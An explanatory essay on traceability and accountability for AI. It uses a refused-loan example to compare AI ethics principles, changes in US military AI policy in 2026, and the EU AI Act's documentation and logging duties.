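# Responsibility and traceability as design principles for AI, and whether learned systems can meet them

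## Traceability and learned systems: the basic ideas

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome back to what a system did, how and why people built it, and who was responsible. Software engineers have long wanted it for ordinary programs, and published principles and laws now require it for artificial intelligence. They require it because somebody should answer for any harm a computer system causes, and nobody can do that properly unless someone can reconstruct what happened.

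Most of what people now call AI consists of learned systems, which get their behaviour from parameters (adjustable numbers, from a handful to trillions) fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Ordinary programs also do unexpected things, but a trained reader can follow the step that each line states. In a large learned system, nobody chose the individual parameters, and few people could say what any one of them does.

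### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever it estimates the applicant's risk of default (failing to repay) at 0.40 or more. A programmer could write the rule for estimating that risk in three lines. If income is low and job history is short, the risk is 0.60. If only income is low, it is 0.20. Otherwise, it is 0.10. A refused applicant's lawyer can find the line that applied, see that it joins two conditions with "and", and ask the bank who wrote it that way and why.

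With a learned model nobody writes those lines. The programmer writes a training procedure instead, and supplies records of past loans: what the bank knew about each borrower, and whether the borrower repaid. The procedure starts from arbitrary parameter values, estimates the risk for borrowers in the records, compares the estimates with what actually happened, shifts the parameters slightly so as to shrink the error, and repeats this many times over. The finished model might give exactly the same estimates as the written rule:

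| Applicant | Estimated risk | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | Loan granted |
| Low income only | 0.20 | Loan granted |
| Short job history only | 0.10 | Loan granted |
| Low income and short job history | 0.60 | Loan refused |

Low income alone adds 0.10 to the ordinary applicant's risk, and a short job history alone adds nothing. If the two effects added up, an applicant with both would have a risk of 0.20 and get the loan. The model gives 0.60, so the other 0.40 comes from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. This makes "why was I refused?" hard to answer even in so small a case, because the applicant would have got the loan with either factor alone.

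A four-row table also understates the difficulty of real cases. Two yes-or-no facts about each applicant give four possible combinations, but thirty give 2³⁰, a little over a billion, and no one can read a table that long.

According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), the standard tool in regulated retail lending is still logistic regression, which is much simpler than the system in the example. It gives each factor a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability. It is also a learned system, since the weights come from data, but it has a single readable number per factor. In its basic form, logistic regression could not produce the table above. Since a short job history alone leaves the risk at 0.10, its weight would have to be zero, and the applicant with both factors would come out at 0.20. Someone would have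 to add a separate term for the combination by hand. More flexible methods, such as large collections of decision trees, learn combinations during training without anyone specifying them. The paper cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which such collections beat logistic regression by 3 to 5 points on AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks a borrower who will default as riskier than one who will repay (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect).

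*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54.12% of European banks were using AI to assess creditworthiness as of November 2024. This is a share of banks, not loans, so it doesn't show how many refusals depend on a model like the one in the example. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of the financial firms surveyed were using AI of some kind and that third parties supplied about a third of the uses. The provider, which builds or sells a system, is therefore often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it, and each may hold records that the other lacks.

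### Four things that traceability can mean

Definitions of traceability vary widely in scope. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, as quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), covers only how far one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) goes much further and requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. It is useful to separate the parts of these broad definitions because a bank could satisfy one part and fail another.

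The operating record is the log of a system's inputs, outputs, actions, versions and times. For the refused loan, it would hold the application as received, the values "low income" and "short job history", the model's version number, the output of 0.60, the threshold of 0.40 then in force, the time, and the refusal letter. A good operating record would also cover what happened before and after the model ran. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender system, describes a line of research on "decision provenance" whose proponents want to follow data across all the connected components and organisations, not just inspect the model. This could help if, in the loan case, the job history came from an outside payroll database with the wrong starting date. With the right date, the applicant's only risk factor would be low income, the risk would be 0.20, and the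 bank would grant the loan. A log that began at the model's input would show the model working correctly but not the error in the database.

The development record consists of the documents showing how a system was made: its purpose, data, design choices, tests and versions. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these records "about" a system from records "from" it, which form the operating record. Here the development record would show which past loans the bank trained on and from which years, what it counted as a default, why it set the threshold at 0.40, and how many borrowers in the data had both a low income and a short job history. If there were only eleven such borrowers, the 0.60 would be poorly supported. The record should also show whether anyone asked if job history belonged in the model. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) describes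 a credit model that learns to use the quality of a borrower's clothing. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, though they may well go with a good income, and Kroll argues that a proper validation process should reject such a model.

The authority record is the evidence of who approved, instructed, supervised or could have stopped the system. American federal security guidance, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* also quotes, includes the design principle that it should be possible to trace an action to the entity on whose behalf it happens. For the loan, the authority record would name the committee that approved this version of the model and any conditions it set, the manager who could have suspended it, and the loan officer, if there was one, who saw the case and had the power to override it. Software can capture some of this automatically, such as the fact that an officer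 pressed "confirm", but only the officer can supply the reason.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a similar example. An imaginary bank deploys a chatbot, built on an outside provider's language model, to answer mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for that customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs technical facts: which version was running, with what instructions and settings, and for which group of users. It also needs to know who approved the deployment, whether anyone applied an emergency fix, and who authorised it. The paper notes that many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

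An explanation of the computation is an account of why the learned function gave a particular output for a particular input. For the refused loan, it might be that low income and short job history together raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.60, and that with either one alone it would have stayed below 0.40. Anyone can work that out from the four-row table. For a model with a hundred inputs and a million parameters, someone has to extract the explanation, and logging alone can't provide it. The bank could store every parameter and every multiplication that led to 0.60, but neither the applicant nor the loan officer could follow this complete record of the arithmetic.

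Kroll distinguishes understanding a system through its design, goals and mechanism from understanding it through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. The written rule and the learned model in the example give every applicant the same number, so they differ only in the first respect.

### Accountability, responsibility, transparency, explainability

These four words mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably, especially in policy documents. Traceability is not quite the same as any of them.

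Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who called the first party the "actor" and the second the "forum". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as leaving any real arrangement to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the loan example, the accountable party might be the bank, but the model is not a party to the relation. The bank might be accountable for this one refusal or for a pattern of refusals, and to the applicant, a regulator or a court. The circumstances determine what the bank must provide, such as reasons within thirty days or a new decision by a person.

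Responsibility is the wider and older notion. In one common sense, a person is responsible for an outcome if they caused it, and blameworthy if they caused it through some fault. Cooper and colleagues take this account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Responsibility and accountability usually overlap, but a person can have one without the other. An analyst who carelessly mislabelled the training data may be to blame for the refusal but never face a regulator. The bank's chief risk officer may have to face the regulator because of their post, even if they did nothing wrong.

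Transparency means that the people who need information about a system can get it. Cooper and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Without it, outsiders cannot identify who caused a harm, but the bank could publish its whole model and still give the refused applicant no one to complain to. Disclosing more information is not enough either. According to Chappidi and colleagues, information supports accountability only when it is relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives it.

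Explainability is the degree to which someone can give an understandable account of a system's outputs. A system can be explainable without being transparent. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes models, for uses such as loan approval, that consist of short "if-else" rules that anyone could read but their owner prefers to keep hidden. The reverse happens when a company publishes every parameter of a large network but nobody can explain what the network does.

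### Where opacity comes from

Quite different things may prevent an outsider from telling why the bank refused the loan. The most widely used classification, from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, separates three sources of opacity.

One is secrecy. The bank, or the provider that sold it the model, may know how the model reaches its estimate but decline to say, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the system. Simple models are harder to keep secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* points out that if each explanation quotes the true rule, and there are few rules, outsiders can soon piece the model together.

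Another is a lack of technical literacy. Reading code and statistics is a specialist skill, so most applicants and judges may still not understand a system even when it is fully disclosed. The firms using these systems can have the same problem. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, a trade-press account of the Bank of England survey, reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of what they were deploying. The survey covered 118 firms and appeared in November 2024, so the figure is dated. It may also partly reflect secrecy rather than limited literacy, since some firms may have bought models from providers that would not disclose how they work.

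Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of learned models. Even an expert with full access struggles to understand a model that weighs many inputs at once to minimise error, because it does not proceed by steps that resemble human reasoning. Burrell's examples were a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits, both tiny by present standards. Size alone accounts for part of the difficulty. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on rules for financial decisions, observes that even readable models such as rule lists and decision trees become harder to follow as they grow.

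The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A court order can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lack of technical literacy, but neither helps much when even the expert cannot follow the model.

### What "can it be required?" asks

Whether it makes sense for a legislature to require traceability of a learned system depends on three questions, each of which arises separately for the operating record, the development record, the authority record and the explanation of the computation.

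- Is it technically possible? Someone has to be able to produce the record or the explanation, and it has to be correct. *Outlining Traceability* set the requirements found in policy documents against the tools available to engineers and found gaps between them.
- Does it achieve its purpose? Suppose the bank can produce everything described above. It is a further matter whether the applicant then gets a wrong starting date corrected, or whether a regulator notices that the model treats some group badly. Keeping records has effects of its own, too. Chappidi and colleagues argue that it changes how an organisation works, and that staff may adapt to the record-keeping or try to evade it.
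- Can anyone check compliance? When the bank hands over a log with the entry 0.60 in it, the regulator needs some way to tell that the log is complete, that nobody has altered it, and that the version named in it is the one that really ran. This is why Ojewale and colleagues build tamper-evidence into their definition of an audit trail, an ordered and protected set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct events. An explanation needs a different kind of check. The bank may tell the applicant that income was the reason, and someone has to be able to establish whether that is true of the model.

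## What the published principles ask for

Since about 2010, governments, professional bodies and groups of researchers have published principles for designing robots and AI. Most are voluntary, so a company that ignores one faces no penalty unless a law or a contract repeats it. Much of the talk of "responsible" and "traceable" AI still comes from them. The main texts agree that people or their institutions must answer for what a system does, but they differ much more over what anyone should be able to find out afterwards.

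### Somebody to answer for it

In September 2010 two British research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), brought together technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists to write rules for robotics. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the five rules, which first appeared online in 2011. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because those laws are instructions to the robot. The group thought real rules have to address the people who design, sell and use robots.

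Rule 2 makes humans the responsible agents, and rule 5 adds that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The British vehicle agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but dog and cat owners don't have to register. The group preferred the car model for robots because someone harmed by a robot may want compensation as well as an end to the harm. It suggested either a public register or a searchable online licence for every robot, naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired it. This record would only give a victim a starting point. If bad design and a user's modifications both contributed to a malfunction, the designer and user might share the fault, and ordinary liability law would divide it between them.

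This provides only part of the authority record, because it identifies a responsible person but not who approved a particular use or could have stopped it. The rules don't call for an operating log or an explanation of why a robot did something. Under a similar rule, the refused loan applicant would learn whom to complain to but nothing about the estimate of 0.60. Boden and colleagues mention that robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee, but conclude that one or more humans will still be responsible. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, replied that we first need to understand how replacing human agency with robotic agency affects who can be responsible.

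The next important text, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016), came from researchers connected with FAT/ML, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It begins by ruling out "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, explicitly including cases that involve machine learning. Its principle of responsibility is more modest. Under it, a company should give people outside a visible way to seek redress and designate someone inside who must fix problems in good time. An article about the principles, excerpted by The Living Library, adds that this is not a statement about legal responsibility. The designated person's role is to fix the system, and they may have had no part in causing the harm.

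Diakopoulos and colleagues also want developers to write down who has the power to change the system during design, just before launch and after launch. Unlike a register of owners, this record would show whether anybody in the loan case could have changed the threshold once complaints came in.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, put the duty on institutions rather than a designated person. Its US policy council issued a statement in January 2017 (reproduced in EduTechWiki's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*), followed in May by a joint version with the European council (ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, 2017). Under the accountability principle, institutions are responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when it isn't feasible to explain in detail how those algorithms produced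 their results. The ACM's 2022 *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* keeps this clause and extends the duty to the whole deployed system as well as its parts.

That clause matters for learned systems because, if responsibility depended on explanation, a bank could escape it by choosing a model that nobody understands. The ACM's position removes that incentive, since the bank cannot use ignorance as an excuse, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what went wrong.

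### What the people involved should be able to find out

The same 2017 ACM statement has a separate principle of auditability, under which institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them where someone suspects harm (reprinted in American Scientist, 2017). These records cover both a system's development (the models and data) and its operation (the decisions).

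The European Commission's expert group on AI treated traceability as one of three parts of transparency in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, recounts that the other two are explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. Traceability here means documenting the whole development process and tracking how the model functions in use. For the expert group, this included how people gathered and labelled the data and what decisions the system made.

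The group also accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and offered traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities as alternatives. The European text therefore treats records partly as a substitute for explanation. This is sensible if the aim is to find a faulty dataset or an unauthorised change. It is less satisfactory for an applicant who has been told that her data were correct and the right version was running, but who still wants to know why she was refused.

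The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) principles, also from 2019, have the widest official backing of these texts. Joanna Bryson, who helped to write the EPSRC rules, now prefers them. In a 2023 note added to her commentary on the older rules, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), she calls the five principles that the G20 shares with the OECD the best "top 5" and points out that China and 49 other nations signed up to them.

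The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, to ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The 2019 version placed this request under robustness, security and safety, and the 2024 revision moved it to accountability with little change in wording. Records that had served mainly to show that a system was safe now serve to show who should answer for it. The word "decisions" remains ambiguous. It might mean the choices people made while building the system, the system's own outputs, or both, and a company could keep quite different records depending on its reading.

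The OECD is more cautious about explanation than Diakopoulos and colleagues, who want companies to explain algorithmic decisions to end-users in non-technical terms and suggest that developers using machine learning consider a directly interpretable model. The revised OECD text asks for plain information on the factors and logic behind an output where this is "feasible and useful", so it largely does not cover the models that are hardest to explain.

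The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after 15 months of consultation by an advisory board. Unusually, one of them is named "traceable". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* states that the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of AI technology, of how people develop it and of its "operational methods". This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

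The "traceable" principle requires a development record and staff who understand the technology in general. Despite its name, it does not clearly require anyone to trace an outcome back to its cause. "Operational methods" most naturally means how to operate the system, and the principle does not mention a log of what the system did on a given day. Under the neighbouring "responsible" principle, personnel remain responsible for AI capabilities, but no one has to record who approved what. The "governable" principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but not a record of who held that power.

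*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommended practices for US security agencies, gave a fuller reading of traceability a year later. It applies traceability to development and testing, operation, users' behaviour and auditing, and recommends that agencies support forensic analysis in criminal investigations. Recording users' behaviour is a useful addition because an operator may cause harm by misusing a system that works properly. NATO's principles of October 2021 are closer to the Pentagon's. They pair traceability with explainability, calling for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and open to review, and they also call for clear human responsibility.

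The civilian and security texts conflict over who should see the records. Diakopoulos and colleagues ask for an interface through which outsiders can query a system, and for terms of service that let researchers run automated audits. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an adversary could use such an interface to work out how an algorithm behaves and then attack it. Diakopoulos and colleagues also recognise this danger, and suggest a designated third-party auditor where information is sensitive. Outside queries cannot replace a log, because they show how a model responds now and cannot establish what it did in a particular applicant's case months earlier.

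Few of these texts pay much attention to what happens after someone finds a fault. One exception, described in *From Principles to Practice* (2024), is the AI accountability framework of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office. The framework treats documenting monitoring results and any corrective action as part of traceability.

The table shows what each main text asks for. "Partly" means that the text assigns a duty but does not clearly ask for a record of it, or that it asks only for something close to the record in question.

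| Text | Operating record | Development record | Authority record | Explanation of the computation | Of whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boden and colleagues, robotics rules | No | No | Yes: who is responsible for each robot | No | Designers, builders and users |
| Diakopoulos and colleagues | Partly: log of sources of error | Yes: data, checks, public impact statement | Yes: who must fix it, who can change it | Yes, in non-technical terms | Developers and product managers |
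| ACM, 2017 and 2022 | Yes: decisions | Yes: models, data, tests | Partly: the institution answers | Encouraged, but responsibility does not depend on it | Mainly institutions that use algorithms |
| EU expert group | Yes: the system's decisions | Yes: data, labelling, algorithms | Partly: audit and redress | Yes, with other measures where impossible | Developers and deployers |
| OECD, 2024 text | Partly: "decisions" is ambiguous | Yes: datasets and processes | Partly: accountability according to role | Where feasible and useful | All "AI actors" |
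| Department of Defense | Not stated | Yes: methods, data sources, design | Partly: personnel remain responsible | Partly: general understanding | The department and its personnel |
| NATO | Not stated | Partly: reviewable sources and procedures | Partly: clear human responsibility | Partly: "appropriately understandable" | NATO and its members |

The development record has the broadest support, and an engineering team can produce it without solving any research problem. Requests for an explanation of the computation are more tentative and usually allow exceptions. Most of the texts state firmly that a human is responsible but don't require an authority record naming that person.

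### What the counts can show

Two studies tried to measure how much such documents agree. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), coded 84 documents and found transparency in 73 and responsibility in 60, counting related ideas in both cases. No principle appeared in all 84. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), chose 36 prominent documents and found accountability in 35 (97%) and transparency and explainability, treated as one theme, in 34 (94%).

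These high figures show that by 2020 an organisation writing AI principles was very likely to include both ideas. But Fjeld and colleagues count a document under accountability if it makes any of several demands, from impact assessments to legal liability. The EPSRC rules, which require a public register of responsible persons, and the Pentagon's principles, which require careful personnel, could both count. Jobin and colleagues noted that the documents rarely define responsibility and assign it to quite different parties. Neither study counts traceability separately.

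Counting the documents that support an idea would overstate the agreement between them, because they are not all independent. NATO's wording, for example, follows the Pentagon's closely in places. A count also gives a one-page statement the same weight as a text that fifty governments have endorsed.

In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found that most AI principles "provide few specific recommendations" and leave the conflicts within their key concepts unresolved, Computer Weekly reports. His criticism fits the Pentagon's "appropriate understanding", which is very vague. It is less fair to Diakopoulos and colleagues, who ask developers to draw a random sample of their data, check it by hand and publish the error rate. They also ask developers to revisit the social impact statement at least three times and make it public at launch.

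### From a principle to system requirements

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* is the most direct attempt to turn the language of principles, such as "appropriate understanding", into something an engineer could build. Kroll surveys how AI principles and policy documents around the world express traceability, and derives from them a set of requirements for software systems. He then sorts the available technologies by the requirements they could help to meet, which shows where practitioners lack adequate tools.

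Kroll's broad definition of traceability makes these requirements demanding, since the records must also serve the goals of those who govern the system. It also gives transparency a more limited and more useful role, in which an organisation should disclose specific information because a particular person needs it to hold someone to account.

The Pentagon's sentence can illustrate the method, though the details here are not from Kroll's map. A team could turn "auditable ... data sources" into the requirement that, for each version of a model in service, a record identifies the exact datasets used to build it and shows any later change to them. Ordinary tools can meet much of this requirement. Version-control software stores successive copies of files, and a cryptographic hash gives each file a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

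Before a team can meet the requirement that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding", someone has to decide who is relevant (the programmer, the commander, or the analyst who acts on the output) and how much each of them needs to know. The team can then record that an officer attended a course, but a version-control system can't show whether she understood it, or whether what she understood was true of the model she is using. The tools fall short of the requirement partly because of technical limits and partly because the principle leaves those decisions to others.

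Traceability is harder to achieve in learned systems. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes an engineering definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". A line in the bank's hand-written rule can meet that definition because a person put it there for some purpose, but the only reason for a single parameter in the learned model is that its value reduced the error on past loans, which is unhelpful. In a learned system, people have reasons for larger elements: the choice of data, the definition of default, the training procedure and the decision to deploy. Engineers can document all of these, but even an excellent record may not explain any individual output.

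### The Pentagon changes its emphasis

The US military spent several years working to put its AI principles into practice. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set six priority areas. A 2022 plan, usually known as the Pathway, then divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Pathway presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people would hesitate less to adopt a system they trusted.

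In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of what the administration calls the Department of War (the Department of Defense), issued a strategy with a different emphasis. In the memorandum, Department of War (2026), he describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". It was one of three coordinated memoranda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

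Hegseth argues that delay is also risky because adversaries are building the same capabilities, and he judges that risk greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He says commercial models improve so quickly, in robustness as well as intelligence, that a force using models some months old is using worse ones. He also argues that small accountable teams with operators' feedback "within days not years" will outperform a slow central process. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research and engineering, made the same case in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

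The Pathway and the new strategy both call for rapid adoption, but they differ on whether testing and documentation help or hinder it. Hegseth lists test and evaluation, certification and permission to operate among the areas where "blockers" need removing, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles rest on a secretary's memorandum, so the board could apparently waive requirements that come only from them.

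The memorandum's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" redefines the phrase. The department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts. The section does not address who answers for an outcome or how anyone would reconstruct it. Defense One (2026) observed that the strategy does not mention ethical use. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted in the institute's *Tech leader* that military AI needs factually accurate outputs, but asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. The department has kept to this course, issuing procurement guidance in October 2026 in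 support of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The strategy keeps some accountability. Each of its seven leading projects has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month, and Hegseth orders the services to maintain catalogues of their data and system interfaces. An investigator might find both useful, but the leaders answer for pace and results, and the catalogues are meant to make data easier to exploit. The rule that the latest commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release looks harder to reconcile with the 2020 demand for understanding. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the security agencies rely on AI they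 did not build. The companies that built it hold much of the development record, and the 30-day deadline leaves little time to request it.

The department does not appear to have withdrawn the 2020 principles as of October 2026. Hegseth's memorandum neither names nor revokes them, though it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Nine months later, GAO still described responsible AI as the approach that implements them. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires systems with AI capabilities to be consistent with the principles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update to that directive as pending, so this requirement may not last. The web page announcing the principles now carries a banner placing it in a "historical collection", but this archive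 label does not revoke them.

Policy above the department is also changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum and orders new governance policy for national security systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) includes controllable systems and clear lines of accountability among its aims. The policies that follow will determine how much of the 2020 wording survives.

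For now, staffing may matter more than the wording of the principles. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The department counted 378 uses of AI at the time. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

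Even a name, the simplest item in the authority record, has become harder for outsiders to find. After a presidential order in September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, the Pentagon's central AI office changed its name and redesigned its website. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the site listed only the office's two most senior officials, fewer than earlier versions had. Spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. The department presumably knows who does, but the EPSRC group's fifth rule was that other people should be able to find out.

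## What laws and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns several of these principles into legal duties, most of them backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and nearly all its traceability rules apply to those it classes as high-risk. One high-risk group is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The other is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and judging whether a person is creditworthy, as in the case of the refused loan.

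This is only true of the learned model, though. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law) excludes systems that only execute rules people wrote. The bank's three-line rule therefore probably falls outside the Act, even though it gives the same estimates as the learned model.

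### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment took effect that postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new dates, of which these matter most here:

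| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any European bank to document, log or supervise a credit model, though banking and data protection law may. Some of the Act's other transparency duties began in August, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but they concern matters such as marking AI-generated content.

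Many credit models could stay outside the Act even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the market, so a provider can keep selling copies of an old, unchanged system without new obligations.

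The amendment does not settle whether refitting a learned system is a significant change. Suppose the bank refits its model every spring on the latest loan records, using the same inputs and training procedure. On one reading, the design is unchanged. But every parameter may be different, and some applicants who would have got a loan in March would be refused in May. How much of European lending the Act reaches by 2030 may depend on whether refitting counts as a significant change.

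### Documents and logs

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, which marks the 2026 changes, *Article 11* requires technical documentation for every high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and the documentation must stay up to date. *Annex IV* specifies the contents of this development record, including the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned, what the system optimises for, how it was tested, and what the provider has changed since. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so the documentation also contains a small part of the authority record. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

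For the refused loan, this documentation should show which past loans the model learned from and what counted as a default. It might not show that only eleven of those borrowers had both a low income and a short job history. Annex IV calls for accuracy figures for the "specific persons or groups of persons" the system is meant for, but no one will measure accuracy for people with both traits unless someone first thinks of them as a group.

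Annex IV also requires the "general logic" of the system and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is the closest the documentation comes to explaining the computation. A provider could probably satisfy it by ranking the model's inputs by their overall influence, which would describe the model in general but not explain why it gave one applicant 0.60. The documentation is intended for regulators and notified bodies, the organisations that check products before sale, and the applicant has no right to see it.

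*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The aim is "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system that is "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must capture events relevant to noticing when the system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

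These tasks do not include answering individual complaints, and Article 12 does not require an explanation of why the system produced an output. A provider can therefore comply even if nobody understands the model, as long as the system records the right events. This makes the duty technically feasible for learned systems of any size, but it also limits what a refused applicant can learn from the log.

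The article is also vague about what to record. It sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit. A log of version changes, threshold changes and monthly error rates would arguably help with all three monitoring tasks without containing any individual applicant's estimate. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" leaves further room for interpretation, because the Act defines the intended purpose as the one the provider specifies.

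*Article 19*, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Data protection law, for example, may require earlier deletion. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so in practice that law will determine how long the bank keeps the logs for the refused loan.

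Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but employers can lawfully delete logs much sooner. A rejected job applicant who complains after eight months may therefore find that the development record is complete but the employer has deleted the log of her application.

### The missing standards

Engineers would normally look to a technical standard to fill the gaps in Article 12. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request and the Commission then listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that the provider complies with the matching part of the Act.

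Two draft standards cover logging, and neither was final in June 2026. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging in general, including what a system should be able to record and how to structure the entries. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight, and is meant to support the Act directly. Together they should specify which events trigger an entry and what each entry has to contain, details that Article 12 leaves out.

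The choice of triggers matters a great deal. If a log gains an entry only when something goes wrong, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the refusal rate, then it will contain nothing about an ordinary refusal based on a wrong starting date, because from the system's point of view nothing unusual happened. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a practical guide to the Act, recommends both kinds of entry. It suggests recording inputs, outputs, times and users' changes as a matter of course, and adding separate entries when the system misses its performance targets. A bank that followed this advice could reconstruct the refused loan. (How engineers build and protect such logs is a separate matter.)

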